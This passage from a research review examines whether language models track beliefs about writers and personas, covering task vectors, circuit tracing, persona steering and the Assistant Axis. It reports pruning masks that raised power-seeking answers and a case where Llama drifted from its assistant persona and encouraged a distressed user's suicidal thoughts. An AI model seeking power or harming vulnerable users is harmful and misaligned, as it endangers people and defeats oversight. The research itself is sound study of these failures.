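For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a three-state process whose possible beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. They trained a transformer on sequences from this process, then used linear regression to find the plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream where the network's activity best matched the correct weights. The fractal appeared in that plane, even when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled which beliefs went with which inputs, the regression put every point near the centre, so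 searching through 64 dimensions was not enough by itself to produce the fractal.

Another process emitted two random bits followed by a bit that depended on both. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about its hidden state, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The network's layers together contained all the information about these beliefs, though no single layer did. Distances between the network's representations of the beliefs closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) and were much less related to differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This is good evidence that toy models track the hidden state and not just the next token.

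However, Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network used these representations to update its predictions. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so low loss does not require a linear representation. Their processes had three to five states and two or three tokens. They note that for natural language the simplex would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network would have to compress its beliefs.

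A hidden state that changes with every token also differs from an author, who stays the same throughout a document. Shai and colleagues suggest that a model of many users would have to infer both which user is writing and what state that user is in. This pairing of user and state resembles Kang and colleagues' unit, a speaker in a particular state of mind.

### Beliefs with several parts

A network could compress its beliefs about the writer by tracking each trait separately. Suppose a writer has one of three nationalities, one of three moods and one of three levels of expertise. A full posterior over the 27 combinations requires 26 independent numbers, but a separate posterior for each trait requires only two, or six in total.

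Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested this on toy models in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). They ran five small processes in parallel and gave each combination of outputs its own token, so nothing in the training data indicated that there were five processes. A joint belief about all five would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in ten. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, although the residual stream had 120 dimensions. Networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results. The beliefs about the different processes occupied nearly perpendicular planes.

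Separate beliefs cannot record which aspects go together. If a text is equally likely to come from a cheerful Briton or a gloomy American, and from no one else, separate beliefs give each nationality and each mood a weight of one half, so a gloomy Briton seems as likely as a cheerful one. The experimenters created such dependencies by replacing some tokens with random ones. Within a few hundred training steps, the networks still developed a representation with about ten dimensions, even though it made their predictions worse. The networks trained with the most noise expanded it only later. This suggests that training initially favours separate beliefs, though the processes that generated the data were far simpler than human authors.

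Each plane holds the network's information about one process, and all five contribute to every prediction, so the planes are not competing sub-models. In the example, British and American would be two corners of the same triangle, not separate parts of the network.

The artificial data in *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) are closer to a conversation, because two simple agents respond to each other's outputs. A transformer trained to predict both agents learned to represent its belief about each one in a separate subspace. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence, the network's output moved about 98% of the way to what a Bayesian predictor with the new belief would have predicted. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions. These results show that the network used its beliefs to make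 predictions, although the method did not work for every process they tried.

They also prove that any process with two output streams can be described as two agents responding to each other. Such a description is therefore not evidence that two agents produced the data, just as Lee and colleagues' decomposition is not evidence of parts inside a network.

### Task vectors

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, used sources that stay fixed throughout a sequence, as an author does. In their simplest toy experiment, each sequence consists of rolls of one of three dice, each with its own bias. The network sees only the rolls. For each die they calculated a *task vector*, the network's average activity late in sequences from that die minus its average over all the dice. They then approximated the activity h at position t as

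h_t ≈ μ_t + Σ_k β_{t,k} θ_k + ν_{s_t}

where μ_t is the average activity at that position, θ_k is the task vector for die k, and ν is a vector for the current token. The weights β are not negative and add up to one. Yan and colleagues found that they closely followed the posterior from Bayes' rule as the number of rolls grew. The same was true when the hidden source was a table of probabilities for moving from one symbol to the next, or the coefficients of a linear equation.

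Next, they replaced the weights with randomly chosen ones and compared the output with the corresponding weighted average of the dice. The intervention reduced the KL divergence between the two from 0.11 to 0.03, and from 0.23 to 0.06 with the symbol sequences. If the networks had used only the most heavily weighted source, their output would have matched the average poorly unless that source had nearly all the weight, so they were averaging their sources rather than choosing the most likely one.

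The formula failed when the source was a long string of nested brackets scattered among other tokens. The network had to track the whole bracket string so far, which no small set of fixed vectors could summarise. Much of natural language may also depend on details that weighted beliefs about the author would not capture.

When Yan and colleagues added many rare dice to the training data, the network also learned to predict dice it had never seen, using the frequencies of the rolls so far. It did this mostly in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. Removing the task vectors' subspace eliminated all of the network's gain from context on the common dice, but only 12% of its gain on new dice. Removing the other subspace eliminated 96% of the gain on new dice and 4% on common ones. The removals selectively damaged two methods of inference that each serve many dice, not the imitator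 of any one die.

They also applied the idea to 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, most of them base models. Each prompt contained examples of one simple word task, such as translating into French, giving the opposite or changing a verb to the past tense. After one example, the largest of five weights belonged to the right task 18% to 32% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. After four examples, it did at least 97% of the time. By the end of a prompt with 20 examples, it always did, and the right task had an average weight of 0.94 to 0.96.

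So pretrained models of this size do represent which task a prompt calls for. But even in the best layers, the task vectors accounted for only 51% to 70% of the variation in activity. Yan and colleagues also had no correct posterior for comparison, and they did not intervene on these models.

### Prompts that mix tasks

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave large models deliberately ambiguous prompts that mixed examples of several tasks. One prompt contained sums with the answers written in digits, English, French and Spanish, with 20 examples of each in random order, followed by "91 + 83 →". Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22. Qwen-1.5 72B and GPT-3.5, which is instruction-tuned, also divided their probability between tasks.

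The division was often uneven, even though each task had the same number of examples. When a prompt mixed examples of naming a country's capital, naming its continent and writing its name in uppercase, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured naming the capital. A Bayesian predictor could favour some tasks in this way if they were more common in its training text. In one family of models with up to 14 billion parameters, the larger models matched the proportions of the examples better.

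Xiong and colleagues also trained a toy model, an 86-million-parameter version of GPT-2, on prompts that each contained a single task, such as copying the second or the sixth character of a string. They then gave it prompts that mixed examples of two tasks, a kind of prompt it had never seen in training. When half the examples copied the second character and half the sixth, the model gave each answer a probability of about 0.5.

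They see this as support for the view that a model is a superposition of simulators. However, the result does not follow from Bayes' rule if the predictor has learned that each prompt contains only one task. All the characters in a string were different, so an example that copied the second character ruled out the sixth-character task, and vice versa. After one example of each, no task would have any weight left. The weights the network gave to the tasks were more like a count of how many examples fitted each task than like the probability that one task had produced them all. Dividing the probability between tasks is easier to justify for a model trained on web text, which includes lists that mix several kinds of item.

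In Llama-3 8B, the task vectors from mixed prompts lay between those of the individual tasks, roughly in proportion to each task's share of the examples. When Xiong and colleagues inserted a weighted average of two task vectors into the network, the model divided its probability between the two tasks. But it also gave more probability to irrelevant answers than with a real mixed prompt, so averaging the vectors explains only part of the behaviour.

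The model usually divides its probability among tasks only for the first token of an answer, and then tends to continue with a single task. We would expect this from a posterior over tasks. If the first word of the answer to 91 + 83 is "cent", the rest is almost certainly French.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that a seven-layer transformer could perform several tasks at once by using separate attention heads for each. Part of the network would then be separate for each task, but the proof shows only that such a network is possible, and a trained model might work differently.

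### Changing the weight on a persona

Experiments on personas, rather than tasks, have mostly used instruction-tuned models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) studied how the weight a model gives a persona changes with examples and steering. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas, including a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes life has no meaning. The prompts contained up to 128 exchanges in which a user asked whether the assistant would make a statement and the assistant answered "Yes" or "No" as the persona would. The researchers then measured the probability the model gave the persona's answer to a new question.

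They write Bayes' rule in terms of log-odds, where c is the persona, c′ is everything else and x is the set of examples:

ln [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = ln [P(c) / P(c′)] + ln [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the persona's starting weight, and the second is the evidence from the examples. Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering changes only the first term. The effects of steering and examples would then add, so more of either could make up for less of the other.

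The table illustrates this with invented figures. The persona starts with log-odds of −6, evidence from N examples adds √N, and steering adds 2.

| Examples | Weight on persona without steering | Weight on persona with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The same amount of steering has little effect with no examples but raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.50 with 16 examples. A persona can therefore seem absent and then take over after a small change to the prompt or the steering, even if the model has no competing sub-models.

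Across the five personas, the theory's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers. This is impressive, but any theory that predicted an S-shaped curve shifted by steering would do well on this test. The model's evidence also grew more slowly than the number of examples, whereas a Bayesian predictor that treated the examples as independent would add the same average amount for each one. Slower growth could be reasonable if the examples repeat much of the same information, or it could mean that the model doesn't use them fully. The theory also worked when the model had to learn new meanings for "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative", a task with no persona, so its success is not specific to inference about who is speaking.

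Yan and colleagues looked for the corresponding weights inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their prompts listed statements by a psychopath, a person interested in science or an agreeable person, and ended with "Another statement about myself:". They recorded the model's activity at the end of this line and expressed it as a combination of task vectors for the three personas. The figures below are for lists of psychopathic statements.

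| Statements | Psychopath | Interested in science | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 128 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.07 |

The weight on the correct persona ended at 0.96, averaged over the three personas. One weight in the table is negative because the researchers required only that the weights add up to one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave similar results. In a question-and-answer version, the weight in Llama also had a correlation of 0.92 with the model's tendency to answer as the persona would, which links the internal measurement to the behaviour that Bigelow and colleagues studied.

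The final weight of 0.96 is less informative than the steady rise before it or the weights' dependence on the persona. The task vectors were averages from prompts with 128 statements, so a new list of 128 statements by the same persona should get a weight close to one if the measurement is at all reliable. Yan and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative because no correct posterior exists. They have not yet tested whether changing these weights changes what the model writes.

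They also mixed statements by the psychopath and the science enthusiast in lists of 32. The weight on the psychopath rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathic statements. A Bayesian predictor that assumed one of these two people had written the whole list would give a different result. If each persona is twice as likely as the other to produce its own statements, 24 psychopathic statements and 8 about science give odds of 2¹⁶, or about 65,000 to one, in favour of the psychopath. The weight on the psychopath should then be almost exactly one, rather than about three quarters.

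The network may instead represent a list written by several authors, or one psychopath who likes science. In either case, a weight of 0.75 describes what the source is like, not the probability that the source is a psychopath. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by generating several further statements from the same prompt. Each continuation should settle on one person if the model is uncertain between two, but the traits should keep appearing together if it has inferred one person with both.

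### A test of exact Bayesian inference

When Nardo's rebel had a weight of 0.1, the average weight after his next reply was also 0.1, because the possible increases and decreases balanced. A quantity whose average next value equals its current value is called a martingale. A Bayesian predictor's forecasts are also martingales if the order of the data doesn't matter, as with coin tosses.

For example, suppose a predictor initially assigns equal probability to every possible bias of a coin, then sees seven heads in ten tosses. It gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 0.667, on the next toss. That probability would rise to 0.692 after another head and fall to 0.615 after a tail. The average, with each outcome weighted by its probability, is still 0.667. If a language model also started at 0.667 but moved to 0.8 after a head and 0.5 after a tail, the average would be 0.70, so generating the next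 toss itself would make the model more confident in heads on average, without any new evidence.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests whether models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian predictor would. The researchers gave the models data from simple artificial sources, had them generate more, and checked whether their forecasts drifted. The forecasts were stable over short runs but drifted over longer ones in some settings. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian predictor's would. The researchers conclude that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. They warn that a company using a model to fill in missing patients in a drug trial could get different answers depending on the order in which the model generated the patients.

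A defender of the Bayesian view can reply that the test assumes the model has learned that order is irrelevant. Much real text contains trends and runs, so a model might reasonably give some weight to sources that produce them. This is a fair point about interpretation, but it weakens the Bayesian view as a scientific claim, because a defender can excuse almost any forecast by adding another possible source.

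Another reply is that the drift may come from errors that build up as a model reads its own output, which pretraining never requires it to do. Cao and colleagues found such a build-up in ordinary prose from base models. Yan and colleagues' toy networks, which read sequences from their training sources, followed the correct posterior closely. If this reply is right, large models could be approximately Bayesian on familiar text and less so elsewhere. The evidence is compatible with that, and Falck and colleagues' results count most strongly against exact inference.

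### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly picks an object at the start. A chatbot can say it has thought of an object without having picked one, answer each question consistently with its earlier answers, and name an object only when the player gives up. If the player regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the answers equally well.

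If a model names different objects when its reply is sampled repeatedly, nothing in the network had fixed the object before the reply. The text and weights are the same each time, so the network's internal activity before the first new token is also the same, and only the random sampling differs. But a model that names the same object every time hasn't necessarily chosen it in advance, because it might just give that object nearly all the probability.

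A guessing game allows a stricter test. Suppose a model writes that it has thought of a number from 1 to 4, and a researcher asks about each number ("Is it 1?", "Is it 2?") in a separate copy of the conversation. If the model has chosen 3, the probability of "Yes" should be one for 3 and zero for the others. If it has not chosen a number but predicts the answers of honest players, the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, which also add up to one. If the model gave "Yes" a probability of only 0.1 for every number, the total would be 0.4, which fits neither a choice nor an accurate posterior over honest players.

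The test can also take place within one conversation. If a model is asked to pick a number from 1 to 4 and denies that it is 1, 2 or 3, it should say yes to 4, whether or not it chose a number beforehand. In hangman, a model that reveals letters one at a time could end up with a pattern that no word fits. Failing in either game would show that the model was not keeping track of which possibilities its answers had left open.

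Passing such tests would not show that a model had made a choice. To show that, researchers would have to find the number in the network's activity just after the model said it was ready, then replace it and change the later answers, as Ehrlich and colleagues did with beliefs about an agent. The matter is simpler for an instruction-tuned model that can write out reasoning the player doesn't see. If it writes "my number is 3" and the note remains in its context, every later answer can depend on it. If a program deletes the note before the first question, the model is in the same position as the chatbot that only claimed to have thought of something.

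## Whether different behaviours have separate machinery

A network can assign probabilities to possible writers and still use the same weights to imitate each one. The claim that different behaviours have separate parts therefore depends on the two-way removal test, in which deleting either of two parts destroys only the behaviour that part produces.

Suppose, for example, that the earlier text makes it clear whether the enthusiast or the departing colleague is writing. The table gives the average loss on the word after "So long and thanks for", calculated from the same invented probabilities as before.

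| What researchers remove | Loss on enthusiasts | Loss on colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 1.17 |
| A separate block for enthusiasts | 2.24 | 1.17 |
| A separate block for colleagues | 0.25 | 3.57 |
| A shared direction that represents the writer | 0.86 | 1.45 |

In the two middle rows, the network has one block per writer and, with one block removed, has to predict every text with the other. In the last row, the network uses the same layers for both writers and a single internal direction to tell them apart. Without that direction, it uses weights of 0.4 and 0.6 for every text, so its predictions get worse for both writers.

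Steering can produce the same losses as deleting a part. If researchers held the shared direction at its value for colleagues, the losses would be 2.24 and 1.17, the same as after deleting a block for enthusiasts, although this network has no such block. But the network could write as an enthusiast again as soon as they stopped holding the direction fixed. Finding a direction that turns a behaviour on and off is therefore not enough to show that the behaviour has its own part. To show that, researchers have to delete weights or connections and check that neither steering nor a prompt restores the behaviour.

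Real deletions would give less tidy results. Both writers need English grammar, so deleting any large set of weights would probably harm both. Researchers would have to compare the damage with what they get from deleting the same number of weights at random. A network might also have two routes to the same behaviour, in which case deleting one could have little effect.

### Four algorithms in a small network

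Some of the clearest evidence that a network can combine several ways of predicting comes from toy models. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each training sequence came from one of a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 chains, most of which had ten symbols.

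A network can predict such a sequence by *retrieval*, working out which training chain probably produced it, or by *inference*, estimating the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either method can use the frequencies of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs, so there are four algorithms.

For example, suppose two training chains use the symbols A and B. One changes symbol 90% of the time and the other repeats the current symbol 90% of the time. The sequence so far is A, B, A, B, A.

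| Algorithm | Probability that B comes next | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from single symbols | 0.50 | Both chains produce A and B equally often, so the algorithm averages 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Retrieval from pairs | 0.90 | Four changes in a row almost certainly came from the first chain |
| Inference from single symbols | 0.40 | Two of the five symbols are B |
| Inference from pairs | 0.75 | B followed A both times, and the algorithm adds one imaginary case of each symbol |

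Park and colleagues used two tests to identify the algorithm that best described a network. They shuffled the symbols in a sequence, which should greatly change predictions only if they are based on pairs. They also gave the network sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to other random chains, as they should be if the network uses retrieval. Networks trained on few chains used retrieval, and those trained on many came to use inference from pairs. A network trained on 64 chains first used inference from single symbols, then inference from pairs, and gradually shifted to retrieval.

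They then approximated each network's predictions by a weighted average of the four algorithms:

p_model(next symbol) ≈ Σ_a w_a × p_a(next symbol)

The weights w_a are non-negative and add up to one. In the example, equal weights on the two algorithms that use pairs would give B a probability of 0.825. The fits were almost perfect, with a KL divergence of about zero. Park and colleagues conclude that the algorithms compete to determine the network's behaviour.

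Park and colleagues specified the four algorithms in advance and could adjust only their weights, so their fit is more informative than a proof that some decomposition exists, such as the one by Lee and colleagues. The weights, estimated on sequences from the training chains, also predicted how well the network would do on new chains as training went on. This is good evidence that the network's behaviour is a blend of recognisable algorithms.

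But the fit uses only the network's output, so it cannot show that each algorithm has its own weights or circuit. Park and colleagues note that retrieval and inference are both forms of Bayesian inference, with different starting assumptions about which chains are possible. A single predictor that split its prior probability between the training chains and all other chains could also make predictions between those of retrieval and inference.

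They offer some preliminary evidence from inside the networks. They could reconstruct the training chains' probabilities from the feedforward neurons after a network had returned to retrieval, but not while it was using inference from pairs. So what the network stored changed along with its behaviour, but this doesn't show that the two algorithms occupied separate parts of the network while both were contributing.

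### Tracing the circuits

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for the circuits behind the four algorithms in networks trained on the same kind of task. They drew the two-layer transformer as a diagram with 23 connections between its components. They cut each connection in turn by replacing the vector passed along it with its average over many sequences, and measured how much the network's predictions changed.

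This method found a different circuit for each algorithm. In the circuit for inference from pairs, the first attention component copies each symbol into the next position. The second finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and collects the symbols that followed them. This circuit is a version of the well-known induction head.

Retrieval from pairs also starts by copying the previous symbol, but the later steps differ. The first feedforward component converts each pair of symbols into a vector, and the second attention component averages these vectors over the sequence. This average is a task vector, much like those Yan and colleagues measured in their dice experiments. The second feedforward component combines the task vector with the current symbol to produce the probabilities for the next symbol.

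Gibson and colleagues tested the circuits by cutting every connection outside them at once. The reduced networks kept much of their performance, and cutting any further connection made their predictions worse. The results were less clear for retrieval networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, where the proposed circuit alone did not reproduce the behaviour well.

These deletions do not amount to the two-way removal test. Gibson and colleagues traced the retrieval circuits in a network trained on 32 chains and the inference circuits in another trained on 1,024, so they did not delete one algorithm from a network and check that another survived. Even if one network contained both circuits that use pairs, deleting a whole component would probably damage both, since each uses both attention components and both feedforward components. A selective deletion would have to target particular connections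 between components.

The experiment also suggests that a network can have separate algorithms without having separate parts for each source. Each chain here corresponds to an author, and a retrieval circuit handles every chain it has learned. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the task vector from a sequence produced by chain A with one from chain B, the network predicted the next symbol according to chain B. They left the later layers unchanged, so the same machinery could produce either chain's behaviour, depending on the vector it received.

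Yan and colleagues' removals fit this pattern, because they separated the method for familiar dice from the method for new dice, but did not separate individual dice from each other. If language models work similarly, they might have partly separate machinery for recalling a known kind of author and for imitating an unfamiliar one from the prompt, but no separate part for the enthusiast.

Gibson and colleagues also trained linear decoders on the task vectors. The results suggested that the vectors represented the posterior over the training chains rather than the observed frequencies of pairs. If so, when the sequence so far could have come from several chains, a single vector would hold the probabilities of all of them, without a separate circuit for each.

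The same issue arises with ambiguous sentences such as "I saw her duck", where "duck" may be a bird or an action. If researchers found signs of both readings in a network's activity, they would know that the network had not yet resolved the ambiguity. To show that separate circuits computed the two readings, they would have to disable one circuit and find that the network could still continue the sentence correctly under the other reading.

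Gibson and colleagues also found that different machinery can produce the same behaviour. They trained some networks whose second attention component always averaged over the whole sequence, which prevented them from forming an induction head. These networks still went through the usual four algorithms, as long as their internal vectors had about 100 numbers. A task vector of that size can hold the probability of every pair of symbols, so a network can use it for inference as well as retrieval.

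### Strategies that share a layer

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that two strategies coexist for part of a network's training. The networks were small transformers with two attention layers and no feedforward components. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then another example of one of them, which the network had to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training.

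A network could label a character by finding the matching character in the sequence and copying its label. Or it could memorise the character's label during training and use the sequence only to narrow the choice to two labels. Singh and colleagues distinguished these strategies by swapping the labels in test sequences. Suppose character X always had the label 24 in training and Y had 25, but a test sequence pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. When the network has to label X, it outputs 25 if it copies from the sequence and 24 if it relies on memory.

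Early in training, the networks mostly copied. Later they used copying and memory about equally, and in the end they relied on memory. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. Equal use could mean either that the network blended the strategies on every sequence or that it used one for some characters and the other for the rest.

Singh and colleagues located the change by combining layers from different stages of training. When they replaced the second layer of networks from various stages with the one from the end of training, the networks behaved almost as before, except very early in training. When they fixed the first layer at a particular stage, the network's behaviour stopped changing. The attention heads in the first layer had switched from attending to the previous item to attending to the current one, while the second layer's function stayed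 much the same.

Copying and memory therefore competed for the first layer and shared the second, which Singh and colleagues call "coopetition". Deleting the second layer would destroy both strategies, because the first layer contributes almost nothing directly to the output. The memory strategy also depended on the first layer. Disrupting either of the two main ways the second layer used the first reduced accuracy on a memory test from 98.7% to below 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

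Sharing also helped the copying strategy develop, because it could use machinery that had formed for the memory strategy. Copying was hard for networks to learn when the labels changed from sequence to sequence, which made memory useless. Networks learned it quickly when Singh and colleagues gave them the second layer of a network that had finished training on the original task and relied on memory.

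A language model has far more layers and much more to learn, so it may not divide the work this way. But the experiment shows that two strategies can share machinery even when they give opposite answers to the same question. Two characters who disagree about everything could also share machinery.

### Competition during training

Circuits can also compete over which of them develops. Gibson and colleagues explain this with a formula for two circuits, a and b, whose predictions the network averages:

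π = ϑπ_a + (1 − ϑ)π_b

Here π is the probability of the next symbol, and ϑ is the weight on circuit a. If a gives the correct symbol a higher probability than b does, training raises ϑ. The change in ϑ also affects how fast each circuit learns, because the correction to a is proportional to ϑ/π and the correction to b is proportional to (1 − ϑ)/π.

Suppose circuit a gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.4 and circuit b gives it 0.2. With equal weights, the two receive equal corrections. If a's weight, ϑ, rises to 0.9, the correction to a grows by about 40%, while the correction to b shrinks to about a sixth of its earlier size. A circuit that gets ahead early can therefore keep its lead even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

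They tested this account near the point, about 94 training chains, at which networks switch from retrieval to inference based on pairs. Of 64 networks trained on the same chains from different random starting weights, some learned this inference early and others still hadn't learned it after 50,000 training steps. Making the inference circuit develop more slowly roughly doubled the number of chains needed for networks to use inference instead of retrieval. Making retrieval easier, by including information about which chain had produced each sequence, raised the number about tenfold.

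Here circuits compete while training builds them, and a network can end up with only one. The view that a language model contains competing sub-models requires several to remain after training. That could happen if each sub-model predicted some texts best and the weight ϑ depended on the text, so that training kept correcting all of them.

Developers could encourage separate machinery. Suppose they gave a network two complete branches and, after each text, updated only the branch with the lower loss. If one branch started out slightly better at predicting enthusiasts and the other at predicting colleagues, each update would make the branches more specialised. Deleting a branch would then mainly remove the network's ability to predict one kind of writer. But training might divide the texts by language or subject instead of by author. Ordinary pretraining has no step that assigns a text to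 a branch, because it calculates a single loss and adjusts all the weights that contributed to it.

### Personality subnetworks

The most direct claim to have found separate machinery for personas in language models comes from Ye and colleagues, who extract personality subnetworks by switching off weights. Their basic method scores the weight w_ij, which connects input j to output i, as

S_ij = |w_ij| × A_j

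where A_j is the average size of input j when the model reads text typical of the persona. For each output, the method keeps the highest-scoring weights, often 40% of them. A weight of 0.5 on an input with an average size of 0.2 scores 0.1, for example, so the method would prefer a weight of 0.2 on an input with an average size of 1.

The factor |w_ij| is the same for every persona, and many inputs are probably active in any English text. Much of each mask, the list of weights to keep, may therefore consist of weights that matter for English in general. This would help explain why the masks for opposed Myers-Briggs traits differ by only about 1%. It also fits the finding that Llama-3-8B lost little general ability under the masks. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 0.378 to between 0.362 and 0.369.

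Ye and colleagues also use a contrastive method, which ranks weights by how differently two opposed personas use them. It first selects the weights for one persona, such as an AI that seeks power, and then excludes them from the mask for its opposite, so the two masks cannot share any weights. The method would also produce two non-overlapping masks for the odd and even pages of the same novel.

The main behavioural test measured how often Llama-2-13B picked the answer that matched a given behaviour, shown below as percentages. The ordinary and contrastive masks come from the same family of pruning methods.

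| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 41.0 | 44.0 |
| Relevant examples in the prompt | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary mask | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| Contrastive mask | 56.5 | 64.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0 | 71.0 |

Switching off weights changed the model's behaviour more than prompting did, without any further training, but the effect was modest for power-seeking. Each item paired an answer that showed the behaviour with one that showed its opposite, so guessing would be right about half the time. Fine-tuning, which can change weights instead of only removing them, worked better for both behaviours.

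How much the masks overlap also depends on the method. Ye and colleagues compared the masks for power-seeking and wealth-seeking by dividing the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.40 and 0.24 for the two ordinary methods, and 0.18 and 0.16 for their contrastive versions. For comparison, two masks that each kept a random 40% of the weights would score 0.25. The model was the same each time, so these figures reflect how researchers select weights as much as how the model is organised.

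At the best reported setting, the masks produced the intended Myers-Briggs type 75% of the time. One failure involved INFJ and INFP, which differ in only one of the four traits. The model should have switched to INFP but produced a neighbouring type instead. Near the top of the network, its activity for the two types was almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction). If each type had its own independent part, switching between similar types should not be especially difficult.

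Ye and colleagues offer a further experiment as evidence of cause and effect. Llama-3-8B normally answered a personality questionnaire like an ENFJ, but masking some of its weights made it answer like an INFP. They then restored the masked weights in one place at a time. Restoring one early feedforward matrix changed the balance from 15–4 in favour of perceiving to 13–6 in favour of judging, and also weakened the other INFP traits. Restoring one attention matrix had little effect.

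This shows that switching off weights in particular places caused part of the change in behaviour, but not that the remaining weights belong to INFP. The switched-off weights may have supported the usual ENFJ answers, or switching them off may have altered a calculation that all the types share. Restoring one matrix affected all four traits, which suggests that the traits depend partly on the same weights.

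A more informative test would switch off only the weights that are in the introvert mask but not in the extravert one. If only the introvert persona depends on these weights, the model should lose its ability to write as an introvert but still write well as an extravert. Researchers would then do the reverse, and repeat both deletions with random sets of weights of the same size. Ye and colleagues do not report such a test.

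Combining 70% of the introversion mask with 30% of the thinking mask made the model more introverted and somewhat more inclined towards thinking, while its other two traits changed little. This resembles adjusting two quantities by degrees more than choosing one of two complete characters.

### Persona vectors

Other researchers look for such adjustable quantities in the network's activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a method by Runjin Chen and colleagues that starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. Researchers collect the model's activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

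v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

They steer the model by adding αv, where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. They can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the activity lies along v.

Any two sets of text will produce some difference in average activity, so finding a vector is weak evidence by itself. Successful steering is better evidence because it shows that the vector affects what the model writes. But steering could suppress a trait while leaving intact everything the model needs to produce it.

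Persona vectors can also be combined. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites work that extracted a vector for each end of the five traits in a standard model of personality, then added vectors together to control several traits at once. This is easier to explain if characters are positions in a shared space, where the direction for a cheerful, careless character combines the directions for cheerfulness and carelessness. If each character were a separate module, there would be no particular reason to expect adding vectors to work.

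### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped such a space in three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, teenager, ghost and swarm, under five differently worded instructions. Another language model checked whether each answer played the role. For each role, the researchers then averaged the activity in a middle layer over the successful answers, treating full and partial role-play separately, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model.

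They found that 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among these vectors. If the vectors had all been equally long and unrelated to one another, it would have taken more than 260. The roles therefore differ mostly along a small number of shared directions, at least in their average activity.

In all three models, the first dimension ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The roles fell in a very similar order in every pair of models, with a correlation above 0.92. The models' ordinary answers, given without a role, lay close to one end of this dimension but nearer the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activity in ordinary answers minus the average over the fully played roles. This axis pointed in much the same direction as the first dimension.

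Moving a model's activity along this axis changed how it played a role. When asked to be a lawyer, an unsteered model typically took the role but still described itself as a language model. Steering it slightly away from the Assistant made it more likely to present itself as a person with that job. Stronger steering often produced a mystical or theatrical style, whatever role the researchers had asked for.

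Models also moved along the axis without any steering. Coding and other practical tasks kept them near the Assistant, but emotional conversations and questions about their own workings could draw them away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted away from the Assistant and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues reduced such failures with *activation capping*, which moves the activity back into a normal range along the axis only when it leaves that range. They report that this did not reduce the models' abilities.

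Capping is a form of steering, so it keeps the model away from a harmful character without deleting anything. It would work equally well whether the character were a separate part or a region of a shared space. The small number of dimensions favours the shared space, because there is no obvious reason why hundreds of independent modules would produce such similar patterns of activity.

However, the map could miss parts of a model that serve only one character. Averaging over many answers removes most of what is specific to a single reply, and such parts could affect too few words to change the averages much. They could also be active in the variation that the map leaves out. On a collection of ordinary chats, the dimensions of persona space accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activity, and Lu and colleagues think the rest probably concerns content and syntax.

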